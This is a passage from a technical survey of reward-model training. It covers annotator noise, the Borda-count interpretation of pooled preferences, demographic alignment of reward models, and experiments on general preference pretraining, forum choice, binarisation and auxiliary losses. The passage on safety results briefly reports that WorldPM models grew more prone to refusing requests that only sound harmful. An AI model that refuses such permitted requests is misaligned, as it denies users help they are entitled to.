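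*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also reports inconsistent ratings. In a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, annotators scored differently worded but equivalent requests more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. No one's values would explain those three ratings, and a reward model personalised to that participant would be learning noise.

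The errors may not cancel out. In the harm ratings, the less consistent half of annotators gave scores 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Relabelling also misses differences in how annotators interpret the criteria. If one engineer reads "helpful" as "informative" and another as "reassuring", each may rate consistently while answering a different question. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods for this, such as interviewing annotators about their interpretations.

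It is still unclear how much recorded disagreement reflects stable individual values. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested a general reward model from the widely used open Skywork series on 200 Community Alignment annotators. It matched 64% of their choices. Refitting its final scoring layer to the annotators as a group raised this to 67%. Adding a correction for each annotator changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

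The method could detect preferences planted in synthetic users, where a user's own scoring rule beat another user's by 40 points. The result does not rule out weaker preferences, or preferences that a linear score on the model's features cannot express. Still, the original 36% disagreement should not be read as the share of cases in which these people's values differed from the crowd's. An organisation with a written policy may be more like the synthetic users, since it can apply the same rule to every pair.

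### What a crowd-trained model estimates when people differ

A reward model gives each response one score, even if the people who supplied the votes wanted different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that score represents. They prove that Bradley–Terry training on pooled votes ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of winning against the alternatives:

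Borda(A) = average over the other responses B of P(A preferred to B).

The theorem assumes unlimited votes, a score that can vary freely for each response, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. Real pairs are not drawn uniformly, and Pukdee and colleagues showed that the fit gives more weight to common comparisons, so in practice the ranking is only roughly a Borda ranking.

A ranking learned from pooled votes can differ sharply from a ranking by average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, so leaving it out is worth 1 unit to each of them. Including it is worth 10 units to each of the other 20%. Including it therefore has the higher average benefit, 0.2 × 10 = 2 against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. But 80%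 of votes go to the answer without it, and the fitted model scores that answer higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The votes and scores would be the same if including the information were worth 1,000 units to each low-income student.

More votes would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. The ranking by votes matches the ranking by average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The rankings differ in the Pell Grant case because a small group has a very large stake in one response.

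Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, show that the smaller of two groups is always further from the pooled estimate, and that its distance grows with the size of the majority. In the example, the pooled probability of 80% is 20 points from the high-income group's own preference and 80 points from the low-income group's. They consider it more reasonable to assume that people share preferences about factuality and safety than about style. That is a good reason to check agreement separately for each feature, although the pressure-test question involves both safety and style.

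A Borda ranking does not always follow the majority either. Suppose 60% of voters rank three answers blunt, padded, vague, and the other 40% rank them padded, vague, blunt. The blunt answer beats each alternative with 60% of the vote, so its Borda count, the average of its vote shares, is 0.6. The padded answer gets 40% against the blunt one and 100% against the vague one, so it averages 0.7 and comes first. Without the vague answer in the data, the blunt one would have come first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda counting, which can rank another option above one that beats every other head-to-head.

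On this uncontested pair, an organisation that prefers the blunt answer would record a disagreement with this reward model, even though most of the crowd agrees with it.

Sometimes the votes form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two thirds of votes favour the first response over the second, two thirds the second over the third, and two thirds the third over the first. To match these votes, a reward model would have to score the first response log 2 above the second, the second log 2 above the third, and the third log 2 above the first, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three the same score. A near-tie in the reward model's scores can therefore hide two-to-one preferences, so the organisation cannot infer from a near-tie that the crowd is indifferent.

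Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect such hidden divisions. Their reward model outputs a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. From these they calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. In one version of the model, r² was 0.89 when they trained on Anthropic's helpfulness labels and 0.77 on its harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 on both together, because the model's input did not indicate which standard the annotators had used for each pair. The method needs no labels from the principal, so an organisation could use it to find the responses that divide the crowd most and have its staff label those first.

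### Whose opinions existing reward models match

An organisation might hope to find a general reward model that already shares its values. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with survey respondents. Elle used each model to score every possible answer to each multiple-choice question, converted the scores into probabilities, and measured how close these were to the distribution of answers in each demographic group. The main dataset, OpinionQA, has 493 questions from American surveys by the Pew Research Center and covers 60 groups.

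The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Agreement with respondents overall depended mostly on the model, ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 on PRISM, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of that range may reflect how widely each model spreads its scores, which affects the probabilities, rather than its opinions. The order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models.

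Another general reward model may therefore favour much the same groups. But the evidence is limited, because three of the seven models came from one project, OpenAssistant, and so are not fully independent. Most of the data also dates from the third quarter of 2024, and survey answers are much shorter than the responses a reward model usually scores.

### Describing the principal in the prompt

Describing the principal in the prompt would take much less work than training on its preferences. Elle tested three ways to do this for demographic groups: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a question and answer stating the person's identity. The effects were statistically significant but small (0.064 to 0.148), and most models matched the target group better without the description.

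Detailed personal information did not help in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* either. It tested the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 on pairs in which one response drew on the user's stored memories and the other did not. The model agreed with users on 58.8% of clear preferences when it was given only the question, and on 52.9% when it was also given the memories. Always choosing the response without memories would have scored 55.0%. When given the memories, the model chose the personalised response 81.1% of the time, while users chose it 45.0%. It seems to have rewarded the use of personal details whether or not the user wanted them.

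Stating the desired style works better, but not reliably. For the benchmark *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) generated four responses to each of 1,097 tasks, varying formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, they then wrote a prompt that made it the best of the four. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers. Two paraphrases of each prompt test whether the ranking stays the same when only the wording changes.

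Among the 24 reward models tested, a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 had the best pairwise accuracy, at 69.97%. A large general language model, asked to rank four responses, was best at picking the right one. It succeeded 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but gave the same ranking for all three wordings only 16% of the time. The Skywork model was almost as accurate on this test and far more stable, at 58%.

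Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and the benchmark covers only style, so these figures may not apply to an organisation's values. They still suggest that adding "be blunt and do not flatter the user" to the prompt cannot replace target labels. The organisation can test this by scoring its own 200 pairs with and without the instruction.

### What the pattern of agreement implies for borrowing

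If disagreement between the crowd and the principal is close to the principal's own noise level for every topic and feature with enough pairs, the crowd mostly shares the principal's preferences, and general preference pretraining will probably help. The existing general reward model may even be good enough without further training.

In the invented table, the excess disagreement is almost all about deference. Borrowing still makes sense, because correcting one known feature takes few target labels. At the table's rate, about 200 of the organisation's 1,000 pairs would differ in deference, and its staff can write more. If the disagreement were limited to one topic, such as political content, the organisation could leave out the crowd's pairs on that topic and keep the rest.

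The case for borrowing from the crowd is weaker when disagreement is well above the noise level and no topic or feature explains it. Whether borrowing is worthwhile then depends on how many target labels the principal has, as in the break-even calculation. If staff often reverse their own choices, clearer labelling instructions should come first, because neither source of preferences can be judged against unstable labels.

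A disagreement rate near 50% could mean that the crowd has different preferences, or that the general model had too little training data about valves and bearings to judge the answers. The organisation can find out which by paying, say, ten crowd workers to label 50 of its own pairs. If most of them agree with the staff, the general model is wrong, and general data that covers industrial equipment could help. If they agree with the model, more crowd labels of the same kind would make things worse. A rate far above 50% is more likely to come from swapped labels in the data file than from a crowd with opposite values.

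If the organisation is building the reward model for the few contested pairs, a low overall rate of disagreement is not enough to justify general preference pretraining, because fine-tuning may not correct the model's judgements on those pairs. In that case, the organisation should use pretraining only if it can set aside enough contested pairs to test the model on them separately after training.

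## What experiments with preference pretraining have found

Measured agreement only suggests whether general preferences will help, so several research groups have tested this by training reward models with and without preference pretraining. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021, *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) did it for simulated audiences, and *WorldPM* (Wang and colleagues) did it on the largest scale. Preference pretraining usually helped, but most of the tests had a correct answer, or one that nearly everyone would accept, so the results are better evidence about competence than about contested values.

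### Small target datasets and models of seven sizes

Askell and colleagues, at Anthropic, used seven language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their general preference data consisted of 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages. Votes determined which Stack Exchange answer or Reddit comment was labeled as preferred. In each Wikipedia pair, the rejected passage was one an editor had reverted as suspected vandalism, so few people would dispute the label.

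The experiments used seven target datasets. One held people's judgements of article summaries. Another, HellaSwag, tests common sense by offering several continuations of an event. The other five covered ethics, with questions such as whether an action is morally acceptable. For each target, the experiments compared the same model fine-tuned on the same pairs with and without preference pretraining, so the gain in accuracy from preference pretraining is the negative transfer gap with its sign reversed.

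With 500 target pairs, preference pretraining on all three sources clearly raised average accuracy in models above about 1 billion parameters, but smaller models did not seem to benefit. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. Each source also helped when used alone, even though the sources included material as different as programming answers and article summaries. The researchers had left out a Reddit forum where readers judge one another's conduct because it overlapped with one of the ethics datasets, so the gain on that dataset can't come from having seen the same moral dilemmas.

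Pretraining on the preference loss alone was typically worse than skipping preference pretraining, and so was pretraining on an artificial ranking that differed too much from the target's.

An organisation with 1,000 pairs falls between the two amounts of target data tested, so it could expect some gain if its base model is large enough. The 1-billion-parameter threshold may have changed since 2021, because newer models of that size train on far more text. The choice of targets creates more uncertainty, because most people would give the same answers to the common-sense questions and to many of the ethics questions. The experiment did not separate the pairs on which forum voters would have preferred the wrong response, so performance on those pairs could have fallen even if the average rose.

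### Targets that contradict one another

Cheng and colleagues wanted targets that differ from general preferences, so they had ChatGPT answer each of 13,000 questions as a researcher (Academy), a corporate manager (Business), a poet (Literature & Art) and a talk-show host (Entertainment). When Business is the target, the manager's answer counts as preferred over answers in the other styles. This produced about 52,000 pairs without human labelling.

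They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on each field, with and without general preferences. One general set was the roughly 91,000 pairs of HH-RLHF, labelled for helpfulness or harmlessness. A larger set, still under 200,000 pairs, added comparisons of answers from a web-browsing model and pairs scored by GPT-4. Accuracy on held-out target pairs, in per cent, was:

| General preferences | Academy | Business | Entertainment | Literature & Art | Average |
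|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.87 | 72.33 | 85.27 | 80.11 | 77.89 |
| Helpful and harmless | 80.94 | 78.16 | 88.29 | 84.91 | 83.07 |
| Larger set | 81.39 | 76.00 | 87.61 | 83.62 | 82.16 |

The helpful-and-harmless pairs raised average accuracy by 5.2 points, which removed almost a quarter of the errors. The larger set did slightly worse, and accuracy on Business fell by 2.2 points. That fall may be due to chance, because the test set has about 2,600 pairs, and if the four fields share them equally, each field's accuracy is uncertain by about three points either way.

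The base model made more difference than the extra general data. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions, the same helpful-and-harmless pairs raised the average by only 2.4 points, from 77.91% to 80.35%. They suspect that Alpaca had overfitted to its instruction data.

All four fields gained, which is odd. When a pair contains the researcher's answer and the poet's answer to the same question, the researcher's is preferred in Academy and the poet's in Literature & Art, so a reward model that gives each answer a fixed score must be wrong for one of the two fields. If every such pair counted once for each of its two fields, any general reward model would average exactly 50% accuracy across them before fine-tuning, whatever preferences it had learned from the crowd. The crowd's ranking of the styles therefore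 cannot explain gains in both fields.

Preference pretraining may instead have made the model better at detecting differences between responses, and target fine-tuning may then have determined whether each difference raised or lowered the score. But the gain may also come from extra training of any kind. Each stage was a single pass over the data at a low learning rate, and the pretrained models were trained on at least 91,000 more pairs than the target-only model. Training the target-only model for several passes on its own pairs would help separate the two explanations.

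The "preferences" are a serious limitation. The labels favour the poet's answer because ChatGPT wrote it while playing a poet, so a reward model can do well by recognising the persona. A real manager might prefer the researcher's answer to a factual question, and two managers might disagree. With real people's labels, the gain from pretraining could be smaller, or it could be larger because noisy labels make each target pair less informative.

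Cheng and colleagues also wanted the customised models to keep their accuracy on general preferences. Using the larger general set helped, but lowered target accuracy by about one point. Training the model to reproduce the preferred answers during target fine-tuning also helped, and left average target accuracy almost unchanged (82.90% against 83.07%). A principal who disagrees with the crowd may not want to keep this general accuracy, since it measures how well the model predicts the crowd's labels.

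### What improves with more general data

For *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange. They measured the loss on three kinds of test as the number of pairs grew, before any fine-tuning for a target.

In the adversarial tests, one response has a deliberate fault, such as a factual error or a fluent answer to a different question. The loss fell steadily for all three models.

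The objective tests cover mathematics, code, factual knowledge and instruction following, where answers can be verified. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on some and got worse on some of the harder ones. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them.

The subjective tests use judgements from Chatbot Arena voters, trained annotators and GPT-4. On these tests, the loss soon levelled off or rose, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

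Training large models on more forum votes therefore kept making them better at finding errors, but soon stopped helping them predict which of two acceptable answers these judges would prefer. By analogy, preference pretraining should help the organisation's reward model more with catching wrong torque values than with judging bluntness.

A rising loss does not always mean worse rankings. If 60% of voters prefer a response, a model that predicts 60% has an average loss of 0.67, while one that predicts 90% has a loss of 0.98, although both rank the pair the same way. Models that grow more confident during training can therefore have a higher loss on divided votes. This doesn't explain the whole result, because more training pairs still brought no improvement when Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores to fit each test set.

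### Length, formatting and different judges

That analysis tested whether style was to blame. It measured each response's length and its numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. Wang and colleagues first predicted the judges' choices from the difference in the reward model's scores alone, then added the differences in style. If adding style improves the prediction, the judges' choices depended on style in a way the reward model's scores did not capture.

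Taking style into account made little difference for the trained annotators but a large one for the Arena voters and GPT-4. The difference grew with training because the reward models relied less and less on style. After this adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one except on GPT-4's labels, where it was still slightly behind. Style therefore explains why the larger model had seemed no better, but not why training on more pairs didn't help. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and these judges also differ in ways the study did not measure.

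Early in training, the models relied on length more than the voters did. As a result, their accuracy on held-out forum pairs was 82% where voters preferred the longer answer and 57% where they preferred the shorter one. Length was only part of what the models used, since always choosing the longer answer would have scored 100% and 0%. With more training data, the 82% held steady while the 57% rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs. Each doubling of the data therefore improves accuracy by about the same amount, so a bias that appears within the first small share of the data can take millions more pairs to reduce.

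More general data can therefore suit one principal and not another. Wang and colleagues used WorldPM to pick the best of 256 responses to each question, then submitted its picks to two benchmarks that use an AI judge. As training went on, WorldPM picked shorter responses. On Arena Hard, where the judge is instructed to look for concise answers, scores rose until about 10 million preference pairs. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge is told only to pick the best output from a human perspective and scores closely track length, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after only 0.6 million pairs.

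### Gains after fine-tuning on 7,000 to 800,000 pairs

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion and 72-billion models on three public preference datasets: HelpSteer2, with about 7,000 pairs, UltraFeedback, with about 100,000, and a collection from the RLHFlow project, with about 800,000. Each run started either from WorldPM or from the ordinary Qwen2.5 model. Averaging their published accuracies by kind of test gives these changes from starting with WorldPM, in percentage points and with style taken into account:

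| Kind of test (number of tests) | 72B, 7K pairs | 72B, 100K | 72B, 800K | 7B, 7K pairs | 7B, 100K | 7B, 800K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (8) | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| Adversarial (3) | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 | +4.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Subjective (3) | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Safety (4) | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +2.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 |
| Tests that got worse (of 18) | 1 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

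The 72-billion-parameter model gained most on objective tests with 7,000 target pairs. On one coding test, its accuracy rose from 60.8% to 69.3%. With 800,000 pairs, most of the advantage disappeared, and on one mathematics test WorldPM lowered accuracy from 87.8% to 86.2%. The largest loss was on a safety test, where the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 91.8% to 89.5% with 100,000 pairs.

Some of the losses are too small to mean much. On the test with inserted factual errors, every reported accuracy is a multiple of 1/258, which suggests that the test has 258 pairs. If so, the 72-billion-parameter model's loss on it with 100,000 target pairs, from 80.2% to 79.5%, amounts to two pairs.

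The three datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and annotators, so their size may not be the only reason the gains shrink. The pattern is weaker for the 7-billion model, where only one test got worse with 800,000 pairs. Askell and colleagues provide cleaner evidence, because they varied the number of pairs within the same target datasets and also found smaller gains with more pairs. We can fairly safely conclude that the benefit shrinks as target data grows, but we can't say at how many pairs it disappears.

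The gains on subjective tests are small but a little surprising, since more preference pretraining alone had not improved results on those tests. In fine-tuning on 7,000 target pairs, starting from WorldPM raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Arena votes from 64.8% to 66.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned useful general representations even where its own rankings had stopped improving. This fits the idea that fine-tuning can reweight features learned during preference pretraining.

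The safety results were mixed. Wang and colleagues connect this to the models becoming more cautious, as preference pretraining continued, about requests that only sound harmful, such as questions about weapons in a video game. The models remained good at recognising truly harmful requests. Maintenance crews often ask about pressurised gas and live circuits, so an organisation like the one in the example should test for unwanted refusals.

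Fine-tuning also undid some of what the models had learned. Before fine-tuning, WorldPM scored around 90% on the test with inserted factual errors. Afterwards, the 72-billion-parameter model scored between 79% and 85%, about the same as without WorldPM. A principal who uses general preference pretraining to improve factual accuracy should therefore check that the improvement remains after fine-tuning.

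All 18 tests come from separate benchmarks, so they measure how well the reward models generalise rather than how well they predict new labels from the people behind each target dataset. A principal would care most about predicting those new labels, which is also what the negative transfer gap measures.

Alibaba is the closest case to a real principal. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two 72-billion-parameter reward models on the company's in-house preference data, one starting from WorldPM and one not, and used each to train a 32-billion-parameter language model. On the company's own benchmarks, the language model trained with the WorldPM-based reward model scored higher in code (64.5 against 56.6), instruction following (66.2 against 61.2), creative writing (78.1 against 73.5), mathematics (62.4 against 60.1) and open question answering (71.4 against 70.3). The creative writing result is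 the best sign in these experiments that preference pretraining can help with matters of taste. But the comparison uses only one pair of training runs, the benchmarks follow the Arena Hard method, and nobody outside the company can tell how far its preferences differ from those of Stack Exchange voters.

### One human preference or many

Wang and colleagues see WorldPM as a step towards a unified representation of human preferences. In support, they report that a model trained only on the mathematics board of Stack Exchange predicts general preferences about as well as one trained on the whole site. They also argue that preference models should minimise "the subjective cognition of a small number of humans", but a reward model for one principal is built to capture those few people's judgements.

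Cheng and colleagues hold that some human preferences will always conflict and so cannot be unified. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which one user prefers a formal response, another prefers a casual one, and a pooled reward model scores both responses nearly the same, which suits neither user. Xu and colleagues note that most reward models still pool all comparisons in this way.

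This is a strong objection to using the pooled reward model as it is, but a weaker one to using it as a starting point for fine-tuning. If the crowd is evenly split between formal and casual, the pooled model scores the two equally, and the principal's labels can shift the scores either way. A crowd that clearly disagrees with the principal is a bigger problem, as in the pressure-test example, because fine-tuning must first undo the preference the model learned from the crowd. The averaging that the pluralists object to is therefore least harmful to a principal where the crowd is most divided.

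In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) oppose any pretraining on preferences. They argue that a standard for ranking responses often has an opposite that reverses the ranking, so no set of general preferences can prepare a model for every standard. Their method, POLAR, instead pretrains the model on a task that needs no human labels. The model sees a reference response and learns to score a second response higher if it comes from the same language model as the reference than if it comes from a different one. POLAR uses people's rankings only afterward, to fine-tune the model.

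The argument about opposite standards is sound for tone and length. It is much less persuasive for correctness, because no organisation prefers wrong torque values. The objective and adversarial results for WorldPM suggest that general preferences are useful mainly for correctness, where opposite standards are rare.

The 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR nevertheless predicted human rankings 5.8 points better on average than a 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. The comparison somewhat favours POLAR, because the evaluation supplies the top-ranked response as a reference and only POLAR was trained with references. Dou and colleagues also tested the baselines with the reference in their prompts, and counted the better of the scores with and without it.

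Reward models trained by the same method without the preference pretraining stage remained competitive at predicting preferences but were worse for reinforcement learning. A language model trained with the full 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 63.2 over 20 benchmarks, compared with 60.8 when the reward model had no preference pretraining and 56.5 before any reinforcement learning. Pairwise accuracy can therefore fail to measure part of what pretraining contributes. A principal comparing reward models with and without general preferences should also use each one to select responses or train a language model, and have its staff judge the results.

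*GRAM* (2025) also starts training without human preferences. Its model first learns to write two responses to each prompt, then learns from labelled preferences which of two responses is better.

### What developers do in practice

Some developers skip preference pretraining. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model that starts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and trains directly on human preference pairs. It makes a single pass through the data because longer training gave no better results. Skipping preference pretraining is reasonable with a base model that large and enough labels, since the 72-billion-parameter model gained little from WorldPM with 800,000 target pairs.

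Other projects stop after the general stage. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, an open general reward model, and adds no preference labels of its own. During reinforcement learning, it subtracts a length penalty from the reward. An organisation could do the same if it disagreed with general preferences only about length, but deference is much harder to measure than length.

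The Skywork developers doubt that more general data is enough by itself. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), they trained reward models on nearly all the popular open preference datasets, individually and combined, and none did better than a model trained on their own curated mixture. This is compatible with the *WorldPM* result, which came from adding pairs from a single forum, but it means the 15 million figure doesn't show how much a mixed collection would help.

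Research on personalised reward models has also looked for a better starting point than training on pooled preferences. *One Adapts to Any* uses the preferences of many users to find an initial model that can adapt to a new user from little data, which may suit individuals better. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) compares this approach with several others. However, the users in its benchmarks are artificial, based on dimensions of response quality or combinations of existing reward models, so the benchmarks share some of the weaknesses of the ChatGPT personas.

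These experiments use models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), which reweights about 155,000 Arena votes towards targets such as expert questions, also mostly uses a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Askell and colleagues found no clear benefit from preference pretraining at those sizes. General preferences may therefore help a model of 7 billion parameters or more even if they don't help one this small.

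## Choosing the general preference data and how to train on it

An organisation that uses general preferences must also choose which crowd's votes to train on and how to train on them. Either choice can change accuracy by several percentage points.

### Comparing forums

For *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums: Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, a general question-and-answer site. They also trained one on Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone. None of these models had any target fine-tuning. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

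| Test | Stack Exchange | Its mathematics board | Reddit | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| Verifiable answers | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| RMB (mostly GPT-4 labels) | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 |

RewardBench and RM-Bench mix chat, reasoning and safety questions. Stack Exchange beat the other two forums on every test, while Reddit was only five points better than guessing on Arena votes. Stack Exchange has few very short answers, which Wang and colleagues attribute to strict moderation.

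Models trained only on votes from the mathematics board predicted Arena visitors' choices as well as models trained on the whole site's votes, which is surprising because Arena visitors ask about anything they like. Models trained only on the programming board, or only on the 170 or so smaller boards, also came within a point of the full-site models on Arena votes. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences do not depend on the topic.

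That conclusion is too broad, because all the boards belong to one site with similar customs. Accuracy on Arena votes varied by less than a point between boards and by almost eight points between forums, so who votes, and how carefully, may matter more than the topic. The organisation probably doesn't need a forum about valves and bearings, but it should look for voters who reward correct, direct answers. Even the best of these models predicted only about 63% of Arena votes, so the part of the standard that carried over from mathematics was probably the part most people share.

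Pairs with close votes seem to be usable, and discarding them would shrink the dataset for no clear benefit. Wang and colleagues grouped Stack Exchange pairs by the difference in net votes and trained a model on each group. The model trained on margins of eleven or more votes was more accurate on RewardBench than the one trained on margins of one or two (85.2% vs. 79.9%), but less accurate on RM-Bench (71.1% vs. 75.2%). Accuracy on Arena votes hardly changed.

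An organisation could also avoid crowd votes by using the first stage of POLAR or *GRAM*. But Dou and colleagues then fine-tuned POLAR on 150,000 manually labelled examples, each with three responses, so their results are weak evidence of how it would perform after fine-tuning on 1,000 pairs.

*Transferability in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) reports that image recognition models that do better on their pretraining task also tend to do better after adaptation. Pretraining performance is a less reliable guide for preference models, because a model that better predicts the crowd's preferences may also have learned more of the crowd's disagreements with the principal.

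### The scrambled-ranking experiment

With real crowds, nobody knows exactly how far the source and target disagree, so Askell and colleagues built an artificial case in which they controlled the disagreement. They put the 676 two-letter symbols from AA to ZZ in a random order and used it as the target ranking. In each preference pair, each text was one symbol repeated several times, and the text with the higher-ranked symbol was preferred.

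They then made four source rankings by swapping randomly chosen symbols in the target ranking 10, 40, 160 or 640 times. They pretrained a model on pairs from each source ranking, fine-tuned it on pairs from the target ranking, and measured accuracy on held-out target pairs as fine-tuning progressed. For comparison, they trained another model on the target ranking alone.

The number of swaps can be converted into a share of contested pairs. There are 228,150 possible pairs of symbols. One swap reverses about 450 of them on average, because each swapped symbol also changes order with everything between the two positions. Allowing for overlaps between swaps, the expected shares are:

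| Swaps | Pairs the source orders the wrong way | Name in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | weakly scrambled |
| 40 | 7% | moderately scrambled |
| 160 | 23% | strongly scrambled |
| 640 | 45% | very strongly scrambled |

The more scrambled the source, the more target pairs the model needed to reach a given accuracy. Past a certain amount of scrambling, pretraining on the source was worse than not pretraining at all. After 640 swaps, the source still orders about 55% of pairs correctly, so a source can do harm even when it agrees with the target on most pairs. The source was consistently wrong about every reversed pair, unlike a noisy crowd.

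The experiment is relevant to values because it shows that label disagreement alone can cause negative transfer in sequential training. Both stages used the same symbols, so input shift cannot explain the harm. Training on the wrong preferences first did harm even though fine-tuning on the right ones followed.

This experiment doesn't establish how much disagreement a principal should tolerate. Its symbols have no meaning, and learning that AC ranks above PQ reveals nothing about any other symbol. Pretraining on real answers can teach a model to recognise a factual error or an evaded question, which may outweigh considerable disagreement. Real disagreements are also less random. If the crowd differs from the organisation mainly on deference, a few hundred well-chosen pairs might correct the model, whereas random swaps have to be corrected symbol by symbol. But a consistent preference for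 deference could persist on topics that the organisation's pairs never cover, and this experiment doesn't test for that.

### Good-or-bad labels instead of rankings

Askell and colleagues ran the experiment to explain why their models had earlier transferred better when pretraining used labels of "good" and "bad" instead of ranked answers. They suggest that a model trained on rankings learns a fixed order of scores, which fine-tuning must then rearrange.

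The conversion, which they call binarisation, works on one pair at a time. Suppose voters preferred answer A to answer B. Each answer appears twice, once with the word GOOD in front of it and once with BAD, which gives two new pairs:

- GOOD: A is preferred to BAD: A.
- BAD: B is preferred to GOOD: B.

The model therefore never compares A with B, only two labels for the same text, which might leave the scores more flexible. We can write a text's score as u + v when its label is GOOD and u − v when its label is BAD, where u and v can differ from text to text. The score difference is then 2v(A) in the first pair and −2v(B) in the second, so the general level u cancels in both. Unlike ordinary ranked training, the preference loss here doesn't push the model to score the answers the crowd liked higher overall, though the model must still learn to recognise them.

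Binarisation raised accuracy after fine-tuning by an average of about 5 points with 500 target pairs and 2 points with 5,000, compared with pretraining on the ranked pairs, though results varied a lot between target datasets. Binarisation also doubles the number of pretraining pairs, so a pass through the data takes roughly twice as much compute.

In the symbol experiment, Askell and colleagues labelled the top half of the ranking good and the bottom half bad. Pretraining on these labels worked about as well as pretraining on the moderately scrambled ranking. This is limited evidence for binarisation, because the labels came from the target ranking and so never contradicted it. An organisation would instead binarise votes from a crowd that sometimes disagrees with it. If the labels had come from the ranking with 160 swaps, about 19% of the symbols would have been in the wrong half. The gain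 on forum data is better evidence, although it is an average and may hide losses on contested pairs.

Binarisation isn't essential either. Wang and colleagues cite the finding in *WorldPM*, but they trained by comparing two different answers directly, and this still helped with small target datasets. An organisation that can afford two pretraining runs should try both formats.

Askell and colleagues also tried keeping the higher-voted Reddit comment in each pair and replacing the other with one written by a language model. Pretraining on these pairs transferred much better to HellaSwag and somewhat better to judging summaries, possibly because both datasets contain model-written text. Such pairs are attractive for a principal because they rely less on close calls between two human answers. But the reward model may learn to detect machine-written text, which is little use when a language model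 wrote both responses in every target pair.

### Adding a language-modelling loss

During preference pretraining, Askell and colleagues minimised a sum of two losses:

total loss = λ · (preference loss) + μ · (language-modelling loss on the preferred text).

The language-modelling loss is the one used to train the base model. It is low when the model gives high probability to each successive piece of the text. They compared three settings with no preference pretraining at all, using the combined loss for fine-tuning every time:

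| Loss in preference pretraining | λ, μ | Result after target fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 1, 0 | Better with few target pairs, then worse than no pretraining |
| Language modelling only | 0, 1 | About the same as no pretraining |
| Both | 1, 1 | Consistently better than no pretraining |

The second row rules out the simplest explanation, that the model benefited only from reading more forum text. Askell and colleagues suspect that the preference loss on its own encourages shortcuts. A model can predict many votes from an answer's length or how often certain words occur, but these features help little with another target. If the same network must also predict the text, it has to keep richer features, which can then be used to compute the score. This would also explain the early advantage, since a crude preference for longer answers beats guessing when there are few target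 pairs but hurts when there are enough to learn something better. They did not test this explanation directly.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) gives a related reason for using a text-generation loss. The new scoring layer starts with random weights, and training it can distort features the base model already had.

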